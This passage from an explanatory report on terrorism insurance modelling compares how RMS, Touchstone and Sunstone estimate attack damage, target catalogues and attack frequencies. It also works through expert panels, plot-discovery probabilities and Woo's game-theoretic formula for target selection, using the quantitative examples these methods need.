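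| Building | Position (metres east, metres north) | Insured value | Distance to nearest grid centre | Distance to average position of A to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100, 100 | $120m | 141m | 207m |
| B | 250, 250 | $200m | 354m | 38m |
| C | 380, 120 | $150m | 170m | 147m |
| D | 350, 400 | $90m | 180m | 199m |
| E | −100, −50 | $60m | 112m | 457m |

Building B, the most valuable, lies in a gap between the grid's circles, so it is not counted. A and E share a circle, C and D are each alone in one, and the grid's highest total is $180m. The geometric search puts A, B, C and D in one circle, for a total of $560m. If the insurer's limit for any one circle were $300m, it would keep selling cover on this block after the grid analysis but stop after the geometric search. Moving the whole grid 250m east and 250m north would also give $560m, so the grid's result depends on an arbitrary starting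 point.

Mitchell works for Guy Carpenter, and the article's diagrams of the grid failing come from Sunstone's own technical document. The geometry is still sound, but Mitchell and Silke do not report how often real portfolios contain a cluster that the grid would miss.

### Damage by distance and by building

A circle treats everything inside it as lost and everything outside as safe. To estimate the loss from one specified attack, which modellers call deterministic analysis, the software applies damage that falls with distance. Sunstone uses concentric rings, with losses of 100% at the centre and 1% at the outer edge. A simpler set of rings appears in the U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026), a form that insurers must complete. Property loses 100% of its value within 100m, 50% between 100m and 300m, and 25% between 300m and 500m, with a small addition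 for fire. Without the fire, those rings give the following losses for the five buildings:

| Centre of the event | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of A to D | $60m | $200m | $75m | $45m | $15m | $395m |
| Midway between B and C | $60m | $200m | $150m | $45m | $15m | $470m |
| Building E | $60m | $50m | $0 | $0 | $60m | $170m |

An attack midway between B and C, 55m from the point found by the accumulation search, would cause the most damage. An attack at E, less than 500m away, would cause little more than a third as much. Exact addresses also matter more than they do for a hurricane, because under these rings the loss for a building 299m from the centre is twice that for the same building at 301m.

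Sunstone assigns the same level of damage to all buildings at the same distance. RMS adjusts for height, age, construction and use, and estimates whether a building would collapse. Touchstone divides each building into small cells and calculates the damage to each, distinguishing the front, sides, rear and interior. It also accounts for the density of the surrounding streets, which can shield some buildings from a blast and channel it towards others. If an engineer showed that B's frame would limit its loss to 60%, the total in the top row would fall from $395m to $315m. Sunstone's rings could not reflect the stronger frame, so B's owner would get no credit for it.

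Business interruption and injuries need their own calculations. A police cordon can close undamaged shops, so RMS and Sunstone use a different distance for business interruption than for physical damage. RMS sorts injured workers into six classes, from those who need only medical treatment to those who die.

Insurers have had few large terrorism claims they could use to correct these estimates. Mitchell and Silke find that all three models rely on generalised effects and that none simulates fire spreading beyond the immediate target. They had not yet run the models on the same standard portfolio, so they describe the differences in method but don't put a dollar value on them.

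### Seven thousand targets or 1.3 million

To go from single scenarios to a full event catalogue, each model needs a list of places where attacks might happen.

| | RMS | Touchstone | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | About 7,000 | About 300,000 | About 1.3 million |
| Area covered by the full catalogue | Cities in seven countries | United States | Worldwide, with gaps in sub-Saharan Africa and Central Asia |
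| Attacks included | Large ones, including sabotage of industrial plants | Large ones | Small and large ones |
| Main omissions | Places outside important cities, small attacks | Other countries, small attacks | Building strength, the insurer's own reinsurance |

RMS includes a target only if it is among the most attractive of its kind, judged by likely damage, disruption, symbolic value and the importance of the city. Sunstone includes small council offices and rural railway stations. The catalogue places attacks only at listed targets, so a chain of hotels in small towns could have an expected loss of zero in RMS's model and a positive one in Sunstone's.

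A longer list of targets can lower the estimated loss. Sunstone divides a fixed number of attacks per region among its targets, so adding many small-town sites moves some of the simulated attacks away from city centres. Touchstone's list has hardly grown since AIR's first terrorism model, which had more than 300,000 targets according to Insurance Journal's *New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk* (2003).

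RMS and Touchstone omit small bombs because these are unlikely to cause catastrophic property losses. That suits a reinsurer that pays only above a high threshold, but the insurer that sold the policies has to bear the smaller losses itself. Of the three models, only Sunstone includes shootings and attacks with trucks, which have been common in Western countries in recent years and can close a business for a long time with little damage to the building.

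### Losses close to the industry's capital

RMS published losses for several simulated attacks with unconventional weapons:

| Simulated attack | Total loss | Property | Workers' compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear detonation, Chicago | $530bn | $323bn | $207bn |
| Anthrax, Philadelphia (larger release) | $216bn | $125bn | $91bn |
| Sabotage of a nuclear power plant, Illinois | $148bn | $146bn | $2bn |
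| Radioactive "dirty bomb", New York | $127bn | $127bn | $0.1bn |
| Anthrax, Philadelphia (smaller release) | $44bn | $26bn | $18bn |
| Sarin nerve gas, New York | $17bn | $12bn | $5bn |

American property and casualty insurers then had about $600bn of capital, so the Chicago loss would have consumed 88% of it. But according to the white paper, terrorism policies almost always exclude such weapons. State laws forbid insurers to exclude them from workers' compensation, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2024). If every property exclusion held, insurers would owe $207bn for Chicago, about a third of their capital. The dirty bomb would cost them $0.1bn, less than the sarin attack.

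RMS compared terrorism with natural perils in the same paper, using losses calculated before any policy terms were applied. RMS does not say whether it applied policy terms to these scenarios. It published the figures while Congress was debating whether to renew the federal backstop, a promise to pay part of insurers' terrorism losses above a set level. The totals support renewal more strongly than the workers' compensation column does.

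U.S. Treasury officials used commercial models to estimate losses from two hypothetical attacks on Indian Point, a closed nuclear plant north of New York City, as if it were still operating. With no large release of radiation, the property loss was $3.9bn. With a major release and the wind blowing south, it was $240.8bn, much of which insurers would not have covered. Changing the assumption about containment thus raised the loss by a factor of about 60. The officials add that real nuclear accidents caused far fewer casualties than such models project, and that nobody should treat the results as "rigid loss or casualty estimates".

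### The scenarios that insurers must cost

Since 2017 the Treasury has described a hypothetical attack each year and required all but small insurers to report what they would owe. It specifies the location and the extent of the damage and injuries. In the 2026 form, insurers had to assume that 40% of their covered workers in the affected zone would die and that the other 60% would suffer disabling injuries of three degrees of severity. Each company applies the same assumptions to its own policies, so differences between their estimates should come mainly from exposure rather than the choice of model.

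The reported losses totaled $4.3bn for Las Vegas in the 2023 exercise, $10.1bn for Atlanta in 2024, $1.5bn for Newark in 2025 and $14.6bn for Ashburn, Virginia, in 2026. Policies from captive insurers, which companies set up to insure themselves, account for $5.8bn of the Atlanta loss, more than half, but the federal backstop would pay $4.4bn of that. In Newark they account for about a quarter of the loss, and the backstop would pay about two thirds of that.

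The totals omit small insurers and liability claims. The Treasury excludes liability because it considers it too difficult to project how people would sue over an attack by a third party. The institute's overestimate of liability after 2001 supports that view, but liability still made up about an eighth of the final loss.

The Ashburn exercise combined physical damage to data centres with a cyberattack on a cloud provider. Property and workers' compensation losses came to only $1.6bn, compared with about $12.9bn for cyber policies. Most of the cyber loss does not depend on distance from the explosion, because a business anywhere in the country can lose income when its cloud provider fails. Each insurer had to choose the provider whose failure would cost it the most, so the cyber total may combine losses from different failures rather than measure the cost of a single event.

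### Using a loss without a probability

Guy Carpenter's 2014 page *Terrorism Solutions* describes scenario testing as the tool insurers used most for terrorism. It calls the method a compromise between accumulation totals, which ignore how damage varies, and full catalogues, whose attack rates are very uncertain.

An insurer can make many decisions knowing only how much it would lose in an attack. If the insurer in the example could afford to lose $300m in one event, its worst case of $470m would be too high whatever the attack rate. Declining building B would reduce the worst case to $270m. The insurer could also buy $170m of reinsurance or sell policies with lower limits. It could compare these options by their cost, and an error in the attack rate would not change how much each one reduced the worst case.

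An insurer can also use a scenario loss to work out how rare an attack must be for a premium to cover it. If the five owners together pay $1m a year for terrorism cover, and the insurer ignores expenses, risk load and all other attacks, the premium is enough only if the $470m event happens less than once in 470 years on average. An underwriter can ask specialists whether the event is rarer than that, which may be easier for them to answer than exactly how often it happens. If their answers range from once in 100 years to once in 1,000, the break-even premium ranges from $4.7m to $470,000 a year, and the scenario cannot narrow that range.

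Insurers also need some view of probability to choose which scenarios to prepare for. An insurer that refused to risk ruin in RMS's Chicago scenario could sell workers' compensation coverage for very few workers in that city. One that covers more than that must either consider the detonation too unlikely to limit how much it sells or expect the government to pay.

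## Estimating how often attacks occur

The makers of the three main terrorism models had no long record of attacks from which to calculate yearly rates, so each used a different substitute. AIR consulted former counterterrorism officials, Sunstone's developers weighted past attacks by their age, and RMS counted plots, including those the authorities had stopped.

### A panel of former officials

AIR released its first terrorism model about a year after the 2001 attacks. Its advisers had worked for the FBI, the CIA and the Department of Defense, according to Risk.net's launch report, *Boston-based AIR releases terrorism risk model*. One of them, Buck Revell, had headed the FBI's criminal investigations.

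AIR combined their answers using the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed early in the Cold War. In a typical Delphi exercise, specialists answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own, often over several rounds. AIR's product manager, Jack Seaquist, said in PropertyCasualty360's *Meeting Terror Risk Modeling Challenge* (2002) that modellers had to estimate the number of attacks per year, the type of target, the weapon and the specific site. He called the result a "statistical synthesis" of expert opinion but gave no formula for it.

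The choice of formula can change the price a great deal. Suppose five panellists put the yearly rate of the $470m attack from the five-building example at 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%. The median is 1%, which gives an expected loss of $4.7m a year, while the average of 1.74% gives $8.2m. The panellist who said 5% accounts for most of the difference.

Analysts can also give more weight to panellists who have proved accurate. In *Calibration of Expert Judgments in Counterterrorism Risk Assessment*, experts answered checkable questions with ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Researchers then compared several ways of combining the ranges, some of which gave more weight to the experts who had done better. If such a test led AIR to drop the panellist who said 5%, the average would fall to 0.93%. But an expert who does well on checkable questions can still be wrong about the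 number of attacks next year.

According to Mitchell and Silke, AIR's panel also broke each type of plot into stages and rated each stage by the resources, skill and time it needed and its chance of success. The panel did this for each weapon and for three kinds of organisation: Islamist extremists, state-sponsored groups and domestic American terrorists. Small disagreements about the stages can greatly change the estimate for the whole plot. A plot with five independent stages succeeds 33% of the time if each stage has an 80% chance of success, but 17% of the time if each has a 70% chance. The panel must then estimate how many such plots a group will attempt, which cannot be worked out from the stages.

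AIR has since both lowered and raised its rates. *Assessing Terrorism Risk Ten Years After 9/11* (Seaquist, 2011) reports that AIR lowered its estimate of future operations in 2011 because pressure on al-Qaeda's leaders in Pakistan had damaged their ability to organise attacks in the West. It also reports that most experts expected jihadists to seek a large attack in revenge for Osama bin Laden's death. AIR raised its estimate of how often attacks were likely in 2016, when Chia (2016), a consultant at the firm, described the Islamic State as the greatest perceived threat. Neither author gives the size of the change.

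A panel can respond to such news within a year, while a claims record might take decades to show it. But an insurer outside the panel has little way to tell whether the danger has changed or only the panellists' impression of it.

Seaquist argued that experience had validated the method, because the panel's relative frequencies for weapons, target types and locations agreed well with what had happened. Of 32 terrorism cases in the United States after September 2001, about 60% involved explosives and another 30% small arms. In a retrospective, RMS similarly called its own model's likelihoods for targets and methods of attack "highly consistent" with later attacks and plots.

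Both claims concern the mix of attacks, and agreement on the mix is no evidence about how often attacks occur. If every rate in a model were ten times too high, the shares of bombs and guns would be the same. AIR's catalogue also leaves out shootings, so many of the small-arms cases have no counterpart in it.

### Past attacks, weighted by age

Sunstone's developers start from the Global Terrorism Database, a public list of attacks. They divide the world into eight zones and treat each combination of weapon and target type separately. Mitchell and Silke set out the calculation, which the developers repeat every year:

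1. Give each past attack a weight according to its age: 65% if it happened in the last five years, 25% if it happened five to ten years ago, 8% for ten to 25 years, and 2% for anything older.
2. Add up the weights for each combination of weapon and target.
3. Convert the sums into shares, and apply them to a total number of attacks for the zone, informed by the number there in the year before release.
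4. Let experts move the result for each combination up or down by as much as 20%.

Mitchell and Silke give the example of a zone where small bombs have struck police stations twice, in 2018 and in 1990. The raw score for that combination is 0.65 + 0.02 = 0.67, which still has to be converted to a yearly rate. If the scores of all combinations in the zone added up to 67, small bombs at police stations would have a 1% share. If the zone's total for the coming year were 40 attacks, the expected number of small-bomb attacks on police stations would be 0.4, and the experts could set the figure anywhere from 0.32 to 0.48.

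The estimated rate can change simply because a past attack moves into an older age band. Once the 2018 attack is more than five years old, its weight drops from 65% to 25% and the combination's score from 0.67 to 0.27. If nothing else changes, the expected number of attacks on police stations falls from 0.4 to 0.16 a year. Even the largest upward adjustment would raise it only to 0.19.

Weighting recent years heavily is still reasonable for a peril that depends on particular groups. Sunstone's rates for Western Europe fell in 2018, after attacks there had declined and the Basque group ETA had disarmed. For a growing group, an average over the last five years would understate the current attack rate. *Danger Zone*, a review from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, cites a study of nearly 400 groups active between 1968 and 2008, which found that groups tended to attack more often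 as they gained members and experience.

Setting the zone's total from a single year's count adds noise. If attacks were independent and averaged 40 a year, the count would typically differ from that average by about six, or 16%. In a zone that averaged four a year, it would typically differ by about two, or half. The experts' adjustment can offset only part of an error that large.

The method also has no obvious way to assign a rate to a type of attack that has never happened, since 20% of zero is zero. Sunstone does simulate nuclear attacks, so its developers must obtain those rates in some other way, which Mitchell and Silke do not explain. And because the database records attacks that were carried out, a country with few plotters can get the same score as one with many plotters and good police. Mitchell and Silke call Sunstone's approach to probabilities "simplistic and somewhat arbitrary",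 a criticism made somewhat more credible by the fact that Mitchell works for the company that owns Sunstone.

### Plots and the chance of discovery

RMS estimates the relative likelihood of each simulated attack, assuming that one succeeds, and separately estimates how often any attack succeeds. For the second estimate, it counts plots that led to terrorism convictions, and it found 30 major ones in the United States in the decade after September 2001. That is close to the 32 cases that Seaquist cited, but both counts come from public records and so have the same gaps.

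Most plots fail because the authorities discover them. In RMS's model, the chance of discovery rises with the number of people involved, since information can leak through each plotter's family, friends and telephones. RMS cites bin Laden's instruction that no plot against the United States should involve more than ten operatives. The instruction shows that he worried about leaks, but it can't be used to estimate how likely a leak was.

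RMS's white paper does not give the formula. In a simple version, each plotter independently has the same chance of exposing the plot, and the plot escapes discovery only if none of them exposes it. The table shows the result for two values of that chance.

| Number of plotters | Plot escapes if each has a 10% chance of exposing it | Plot escapes if each has a 30% chance of exposing it |
|---|---|---|
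| 1 | 90% | 70% |
| 2 | 81% | 49% |
| 5 | 59% | 17% |
| 10 | 35% | 2.8% |
| 19 | 14% | 0.1% |

The last row uses a group of 19, the number of hijackers in 2001. The two assumptions give similar answers for a lone attacker but differ by a factor of more than 100 for a group of 19. An error in the chance of exposure therefore most distorts the estimated rates of the largest attacks, which also contribute most to the risk load. Real plotters are also not independent of one another. RMS points out that the two Boston Marathon bombers of April 2013 were brothers, so word could leak through only one family.

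RMS names three major plotters in the United States whom the authorities did not stop between September 2001 and the Boston bombing. Richard Reid carried a bomb in his shoe onto a flight in December 2001, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab hid one in his underwear in December 2009, and Faisal Shahzad parked a car bomb in Times Square in May 2010. None of the three bombs went off as intended. A count of successful attacks would leave out all three, while a count of discovered plots would not distinguish them from plots that the authorities stopped.

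### When security tightens after an attack

Counting attacks or plots per year gives an average, but an insurer writing a one-year policy needs the rate for that year. The simplest assumption is that attacks arrive independently at a constant rate, as in the Poisson examples for storms. In 2002, Gordon Woo, a mathematician at RMS, rejected this assumption for large attacks.

Woo argues in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* that a very large terrorist attack makes an immediate repeat less likely, as a great earthquake does. He limits the argument to "macroterrorism", meaning attacks that cause more than $1bn of loss or 500 deaths. Governments tighten borders and detain suspects after such an attack. The attackers have used up people and money and still benefit from the publicity, so they have reasons to wait until security relaxes.

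His simplest model has two states. While security is relaxed, attacks succeed at a rate *U* per year, and each success switches the country to strict security. Under strict security no large attack succeeds, but security erodes back to the relaxed state at a rate *V* per year. The average wait for an attack under relaxed security is 1 ÷ *U* years, and the average spell of strict security lasts 1 ÷ *V* years. Each full cycle contains one attack, so

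Long-run rate = 1 ÷ (1/*U* + 1/*V*) = *UV* ÷ (*U* + *V*)

Share of time with relaxed security = *V* ÷ (*U* + *V*)

With *U* at 0.5 and *V* at 0.25, security stays relaxed for two years on average and strict for four. The country suffers one large attack every six years on average and spends a third of its time under relaxed security. If the government made strict security last twice as long, halving *V*, the average interval between attacks would rise to ten years. If it instead halved *U*, the rate of successful attacks under relaxed security, the interval would rise only to eight.

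The long-run rate would be a poor basis for pricing a single year. With these values, the chance of at least one large attack in the next 12 months is 39% if security is relaxed at the start and 5% if it has just tightened. An insurer that priced every policy at the long-run rate of one attack in six years would charge too much just after an attack and too little once vigilance had faded. Insurers usually raise prices after a loss and cut them as quiet years go by, which is the opposite of how the risk changes in this model.

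Woo presents the two states as a teaching example and says a realistic version would need a much larger simulation. He also leaves *U* and *V* to judgement. He suggests that publicity goals and political anniversaries may influence the number of attacks in a year as much as a group's size does, and recommends asking terrorism specialists for the probabilities. RMS's approach therefore also relies on expert opinion, though at a different point from AIR's.

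RMS later cited Britain's response to the London bombings of 7 July 2005 as evidence for this kind of control, because new counterterrorism laws followed. But RMS's own list of undetected plots includes two that came soon after an attack. Four men tried to bomb London's transport on 21 July 2005, two weeks after the first bombings, and Reid boarded his flight three months after September 2001. Both plots failed, as Woo expected of imitators under heightened security, but the authorities had not discovered either in time. The 7 July bombings were also too small to meet Woo's definition of macroterrorism. Strict security may greatly lower the rate of large attacks, but these cases are a reason to doubt that it lowers the rate to zero.

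### Twenty-four years without a certified attack

An estimated attack rate can be tested against the record of the federal backstop created in November 2002. The backstop pays only after the Treasury Secretary certifies an act of terrorism. According to the U.S. Treasury, the act must be violent or dangerous, cause damage in the United States and aim to coerce the public or the government. It must also cause at least $5m of property and casualty insurance losses, including amounts that fall within deductibles and exclusions. The Secretary had not certified any attack by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026).

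If certified attacks arrive independently at a constant rate *r*, the chance of a quiet record is

Chance of no attack in 24 years = e^(−24*r*)

| True yearly rate | Chance of no certified attack in 24 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% |
| 3% | 49% |
| 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 9% |
| 12.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.8% |

The usual 95% upper bound is the attack rate at which a record this quiet would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Here that rate is about 12.5% a year. The data rule out very frequent attacks but can't reliably distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 5%. Lowering the upper bound to 1% would take 300 years without an attack.

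The record should still change some prices. An underwriter who in 2002 thought annual attack rates of 1% and 10% equally likely would have used an average of 5.5%. After 24 years without such an attack, the odds favour the lower rate by almost nine to one, and the average falls to 1.9%, which reduces the expected loss by nearly two thirds. The same record changes estimates for rarer attacks very little. It shifts the odds between rates of 0.1% and 1%, which might be the range in dispute for a large anthrax release, by a factor of only 1.24.

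RMS's white paper does not give the firm's overall attack rate, but one number in it implies a minimum. RMS puts the uncertainty of yearly terrorism losses, presumably their standard deviation, at almost six times the average annual loss. If attacks are independent, that ratio implies a rate of at least 1 ÷ 6², or about 3% a year. The rate equals that minimum only if every attack causes the same loss. If the losses from single attacks have a standard deviation twice their mean, the implied rate is five times as high, about 14%. The 24-year record is consistent with 3% but makes 14% hard to believe. A licensed user of the model could look up the actual rate and test it against the record.

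The Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism, although terrorists bombed the Boston Marathon and killed people in San Bernardino and Orlando. Chia notes that small attacks are unlikely to reach the $5m minimum for certification. A bill that a House committee approved in March 2026 would raise the minimum to $10m from 2029, which would exclude more future attacks from the record. For its first five years, until late 2007, the law also covered only foreign terrorism, so a purely domestic attack could not be certified.

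The starting date also makes attacks look rarer, because the record begins just after the worst attack in American history. Mitchell and Silke reproduce a list of the ten costliest terrorist attacks for insurers up to 2005, and three of them took place in American cities: the World Trade Center bombing of 1993, the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 and the attacks of September 2001. The oldest attack on the list was in 1970. Assuming none as costly since 2005, three attacks in the roughly 57 years since 1970 is a rate of about 5% a year. All three happened within nine years. If the rate were constant, three attacks would fall that close together only about 6% of the time, which is modest evidence that the rate was higher in the 1990s than before or since.

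Under Woo's model, two very different situations can produce the same quiet record. In the first, attackers are dangerous but strict security takes 50 years on average to erode (*U* = 0.5, *V* = 0.02). In the second, attackers are weak but security erodes in two years on average (*U* = 0.02, *V* = 0.5). Both give one large attack every 52 years in the long run and a 64% chance of 24 quiet years after security tightens. Because *U* and *V* are interchangeable in these formulas, an insurer can't distinguish the two situations by counting attack-free years from the time security tightens. But once security has relaxed, the chance of a large attack within a year is 39% in the first situation and 2% in the second. The insurer would need evidence about the attackers themselves to know which price to charge.

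### What near misses can add

Plots that failed provide some of that evidence. In what it calls a counterfactual analysis, RMS went back over the plots of the decade after 2001 and asked how many attacks they might have produced, given the number of plotters and the chance that a weapon would not work. Each plot then counts as a fraction of an attack:

Counterfactual rate = Σ (chance of escaping discovery × chance that the weapon works) ÷ number of years

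RMS states that the result "aligns closely" with the frequency in its model. The idea is sound, because a bomb that fails due to a faulty detonator is stronger evidence of danger than a year in which nobody built one, yet a record of losses would show zero for both.

A rough estimate can start from the three undetected plotters. If each bomb had a 50% chance of working, the decade would have produced 1.5 attacks on average, or 0.15 a year. A 25% chance would give 0.075 a year, and a 75% chance 0.225. The small number of plots adds more uncertainty than the bombs' reliability does. Three undetected plots in ten years give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 plots a decade for the true average. If half the bombs work, that is between 0.03 and 0.44 attacks a year.

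The absence of certified attacks is evidence against the highest rates in that range. At 15% a year, the chance of no attack would be 22% over ten years but less than 3% over 24, so either the bombs had less than a 50% chance of working or the threat declined after the first decade. At 7.5% a year, the chance of 24 years without an attack is 17%, which would not be surprising. Near misses make a rate close to zero implausible, and the absence of certified attacks makes a rate above about 12.5% implausible. The rates that remain plausible still differ by up to a factor of four.

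RMS's claim of a close match is weaker evidence than this, mainly because outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. The white paper gives neither the counterfactual frequency nor the modelled one. RMS sells the model that the exercise supported, and it also chose which plots counted as major, how quickly the chance of discovery rose with the number of plotters and how often weapons failed. These choices matter. In the rough calculation, changing the chance that a bomb works from 25% to 75% triples the result. An analyst who already knew the model's frequency could make the two figures match using assumptions that each looked reasonable. In a fair test, RMS would fix its assumptions first, publish both frequencies and let someone else score the plots.

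Secrecy affects the count of plots. RMS says it has no access to classified information and doesn't need it, because it estimates a rate rather than predicting a particular attack. Woo similarly compares himself to an earthquake analyst, who can estimate a yearly rate without knowing the date of the next earthquake. But the earthquake analyst has a public catalogue of small earthquakes. Mitchell and Silke object that nobody without the relevant security clearances knows how many plots the authorities have stopped, or how countries compare. Agencies may break up a plot abroad or deport a suspect without a conviction that RMS could count.

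Convictions can also overstate the danger. Seaquist mentions that stings caught some domestic plotters, and a man who receives a fake bomb from an undercover agent might never have obtained a real one. The public record does not show whether stings inflate the estimate of attempts more than hidden plots reduce it. Counting a hidden plot that the police stopped would also raise their estimated success rate, so it would not necessarily raise the estimated rate of successful attacks.

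Plots from one decade may also be a poor guide to the next. RMS counted plots from a period when the main concern was al-Qaeda and its followers. By 2016 Chia was describing attackers inspired by the Islamic State who used guns and trucks, needed few accomplices and left few traces for police to find. RMS replies that governments add resources when a threat rises, which keeps the yearly rate of attacks within narrow limits. The rate then depends on how competent the security services are, as RMS accepts. It describes terrorism cover in Western countries as insurance against the failure of counterterrorism, and says that in countries where the security services are weak or corrupt, such as Pakistan, the risk cannot be modelled except for a few heavily guarded properties.

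## Modelling where an adaptive attacker strikes

An insurer that knew the overall attack rate would still have to estimate which buildings would be attacked. Where earthquakes strike depends largely on fixed faults, not on the strength of the buildings. Woo notes that an earthquake will expose the weakest link in a building, but the pattern of earthquakes in a region does not shift to hit its weakest building. Attackers who can choose among targets may look for the weakest one.

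Suppose a city has ten buildings worth $100m each. An attack would destroy 20% of the value of any of the first nine and 80% of the tenth. An attack on one of the ten at random would cause $26m of damage on average. Attackers who identify the tenth and strike it would cause $80m, about three times as much, with the same weapon. A hurricane model can keep the path of a storm separate from the damage functions, but in a terrorism model the damage functions help determine where the event happens. Woo warns that this feedback tends to increase losses.

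John Major, an actuary at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, told Insurance Journal in March 2002 that terrorists change their methods and targets in response to defences, whereas a storm does not change course because somebody has built a seawall. Models that include this response are called adversary models. Most use game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on an opponent's choices.

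### Dividing guards between two buildings

In *Advanced Techniques for Modeling Terrorism Risk*, Major (2002) borrowed methods from wartime operations research, including game theory and the theory of searching for hidden enemies. In his approach, an attacker and a defender each divide limited resources among targets. He argued that even a highly simplified model could be useful to insurers if they had access to terrorism expertise.

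In an invented example, building A is worth $800m and building B $200m. The government has eight guards to divide between them, and a hostile group has one team. An attack on a building with *d* guards has a 1 ÷ (1 + *d*) chance of success, and a successful attack destroys the building.

| Guards at A | Guards at B | Chance of success at A | Chance of success at B | Expected loss from attacking A | Expected loss from attacking B |
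|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 20% | 20% | $160m | $40m |
| 7 | 1 | 12.5% | 50% | $100m | $100m |
| 8 | 0 | 11% | 100% | $89m | $200m |

A group that wants to do the most damage attacks A in the top row and B in the bottom row. In the middle row it expects to do $100m of damage at either building, and no other division of the eight guards gives the government a better result.

The group also has to avoid being predictable. If it always attacked A, the government could move the last guard there and reduce the expected loss to $89m. To prevent this, the group has to choose its odds so that a little more guarding would reduce the expected loss equally at either building. That reduction is the chance that the group picks the building, times the building's value, times the rate at which guarding lowers an attack's chance of success. With seven guards at A and one at B, that rate is 1/64 per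 guard at A and 1/4 at B. Multiplying by the values gives 12.5 for A and 50 for B, so the group has to pick A four times as often as B, or 80% of the time.

These are the odds of an attempt. Since 12.5% of attempts succeed at A and 50% at B, the chance of a successful attack is 10% for each building. The expected loss per attempt is therefore $80m at A and $20m at B, a ratio of 4 to 1. An insurer that treated the odds of an attempt as the odds of a loss would use a ratio of 16 to 1 and badly undercharge B's owner relative to A's.

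The 80% also depends on the group being unable to count the guards before it chooses a building. If it can count them, it does equally well at either building and has no need to randomise, so the theory no longer determines the odds of it choosing each one. Kardes and Hall (2005) observe in *Survey of Literature on Strategic Decision Making in the Presence of Adversaries* that Major's model gives the distribution of losses only once someone attempts an attack. The yearly number of attempts has to come from another source.

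### Woo's target formula

RMS launched its first American terrorism model in September 2002. According to Insurance Journal, game theory was central to the model, which covered about 1,500 targets and 16 modes of attack. Estimating a value and a level of defence for every target would have required far more information than the developers had. Woo's formula needs only a ranking of the targets, which it converts into odds.

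1. Terrorism experts sort targets by city tier, *C*, and by type, *T*, such as skyscraper, bridge or nuclear plant. A low number means that the target is more attractive to al-Qaeda. The experts consider symbolic value, how well people in the Middle East know the name, and the likely economic and human loss.

2. Woo turns the ranks into utility, *U*, the target's worth to the attackers. He uses Fechner's law from psychology, which holds that equal steps in perception correspond to equal multiplications of the stimulus. Each step down the ranking therefore divides utility by a constant factor, and the logarithm of utility falls in a straight line:

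log *U* = *k*₀ − *k*₁*C* − *k*₂*T*

3. Let *P*_D be the chance that the defence fails to stop an attack, and *D* the amount of defence. More defence lowers *P*_D, but Woo assumes that it does so more slowly at valuable targets, which already have a lot of it:

−∂*P*_D/∂*D* ∝ *U*^(−λ), with λ greater than zero

4. The attackers randomise so that the defender gains nothing by moving protection from one target to another. If *P* is the chance that they select a target, then for every target

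*P* × *U* × (−∂*P*_D/∂*D*) = constant

5. Putting the third line into the fourth gives

*P* ∝ *U*^(λ − 1)

6. Taking logarithms and substituting the second line gives

log *P* = *a* − *b*₁*C* − *b*₂*T*, where *b*₁ = (λ − 1)*k*₁ and *b*₂ = (λ − 1)*k*₂

Woo attributes the fourth step to game theory without deriving it, but it is the same condition that set the group's odds in the two-building example. A had four times B's value, and extra guarding had one sixteenth of the effect at A that it had at B, so λ was 2 and the formula gives the same odds of 4 to 1.

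The last line resembles the Gutenberg-Richter relation for earthquakes, and Woo chose the letter *b* to echo it. He argues that having only two parameters to estimate makes up for the formula's approximations. But the results depend heavily on λ, as the table below shows. The second column compares two targets, one with four times the other's utility. The third column is for six tiers of cities, with one city in the top tier and twice as many in each tier as in the one above. Each city has one target, and utility halves with each tier down.

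| λ | Odds of selecting the greater target over the lesser | Top city's share of all attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 to 2 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 1.6% |
| 1.5 | 2 to 1 | 6% |
| 2 | 4 to 1 | 17% |
| 2.5 | 8 to 1 | 33% |

Raising λ from 1.5 to 2.5 makes attempts on the top city more than five times as frequent, even if the national attack rate and the experts' ranking stay the same. If the chance of success is also unchanged, the expected loss of an insurer with all its insured property in that city rises by the same factor.

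Woo says that game theory shifts risk away from the targets of highest utility, because they are likely to be well defended, but he does not say what baseline he is comparing with. If attackers would otherwise always strike the most valuable target, the claim is true for any λ. If they would otherwise choose targets in proportion to utility, which is 4 to 1 in the table, it is true only when λ is below 2. When λ is 2.5, the formula shifts risk towards the top target, because at a high λ extra guards at valuable targets achieve very little, so the defender has no good response to attackers who strike there often.

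### What determines λ

Woo does not suggest a value for λ. In the two-building setting, where the government has already made both targets equally rewarding to attack, λ depends on how each additional guard affects the attackers' remaining chance of success. Suppose protection consists of independent checkpoints, each of which stops half the attackers who reach it. Every checkpoint then removes the same fraction of the remaining chance, so λ is 1 and attackers choose each defended target equally often, regardless of its value.

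If each guard cuts the attacker's chance of success by a smaller fraction than the one before, λ is above 1. In the example, the first guard at a building cut that chance by half and the eighth cut it by a ninth. If guards become more effective together, so that each cuts the chance by a larger fraction, λ is below 1 and the less valuable target becomes the more likely one. Red teams, who act as attackers to test security, could in principle measure which of these is closest to the truth at a particular site. A single λ for the whole country assumes that protection works the same way at bridges, hotels and power stations.

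Woo proposes to estimate *b*₁ and *b*₂ from data on attacks, with expert judgement where data are sparse. This can work for pricing, because the premium depends on the slopes and not on λ separately. But fitting the slopes does not confirm the game theory. A steep *b*₁ could mean a high λ or large differences in utility between tiers, and a straight line fitted to attack records would look the same even if the attackers had never considered defences. The theory does make a testable prediction about the ratio of the slopes, which should equal *k*₁ ÷ *k*₂ because both slopes contain the factor λ − 1. Experts could estimate *k*₁ ÷ *k*₂ by comparing how attractive the targets are.

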